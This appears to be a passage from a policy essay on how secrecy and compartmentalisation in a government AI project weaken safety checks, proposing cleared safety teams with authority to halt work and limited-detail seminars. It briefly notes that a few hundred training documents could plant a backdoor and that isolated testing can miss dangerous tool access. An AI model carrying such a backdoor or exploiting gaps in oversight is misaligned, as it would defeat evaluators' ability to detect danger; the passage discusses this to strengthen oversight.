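Withholding secrets is likely to harm safety checks more than ordinary research. An evaluator who can't see the training data can't search it for the few hundred documents that might have planted a backdoor. Someone who tests a model on its own may find it harmless without knowing that another compartment is connecting it to tools that let it break into computers. Something similar happened at Oak Ridge, where each group followed its instructions and nobody on site knew enough to see the danger.

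The project could clear a small safety team for every compartment and give it the authority to halt work. Its members would need careful vetting, like the examiners proposed for companies, and a team small enough to be monitored closely might be too small to catch every mistake. Including a few allied specialists would make it harder for the lead government to hide a problem, but those specialists would learn nearly as much as full partners.

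A seminar could share some of this knowledge with less security risk. Researchers could describe what a model did, what went wrong and which tests missed it, without giving the settings and code that a rival would need to copy the method. That might still be enough detail for staff from other compartments to recognise a danger. Allied researchers working inside the project could attend too. However, some ideas are so simple that describing the result would give away the method.
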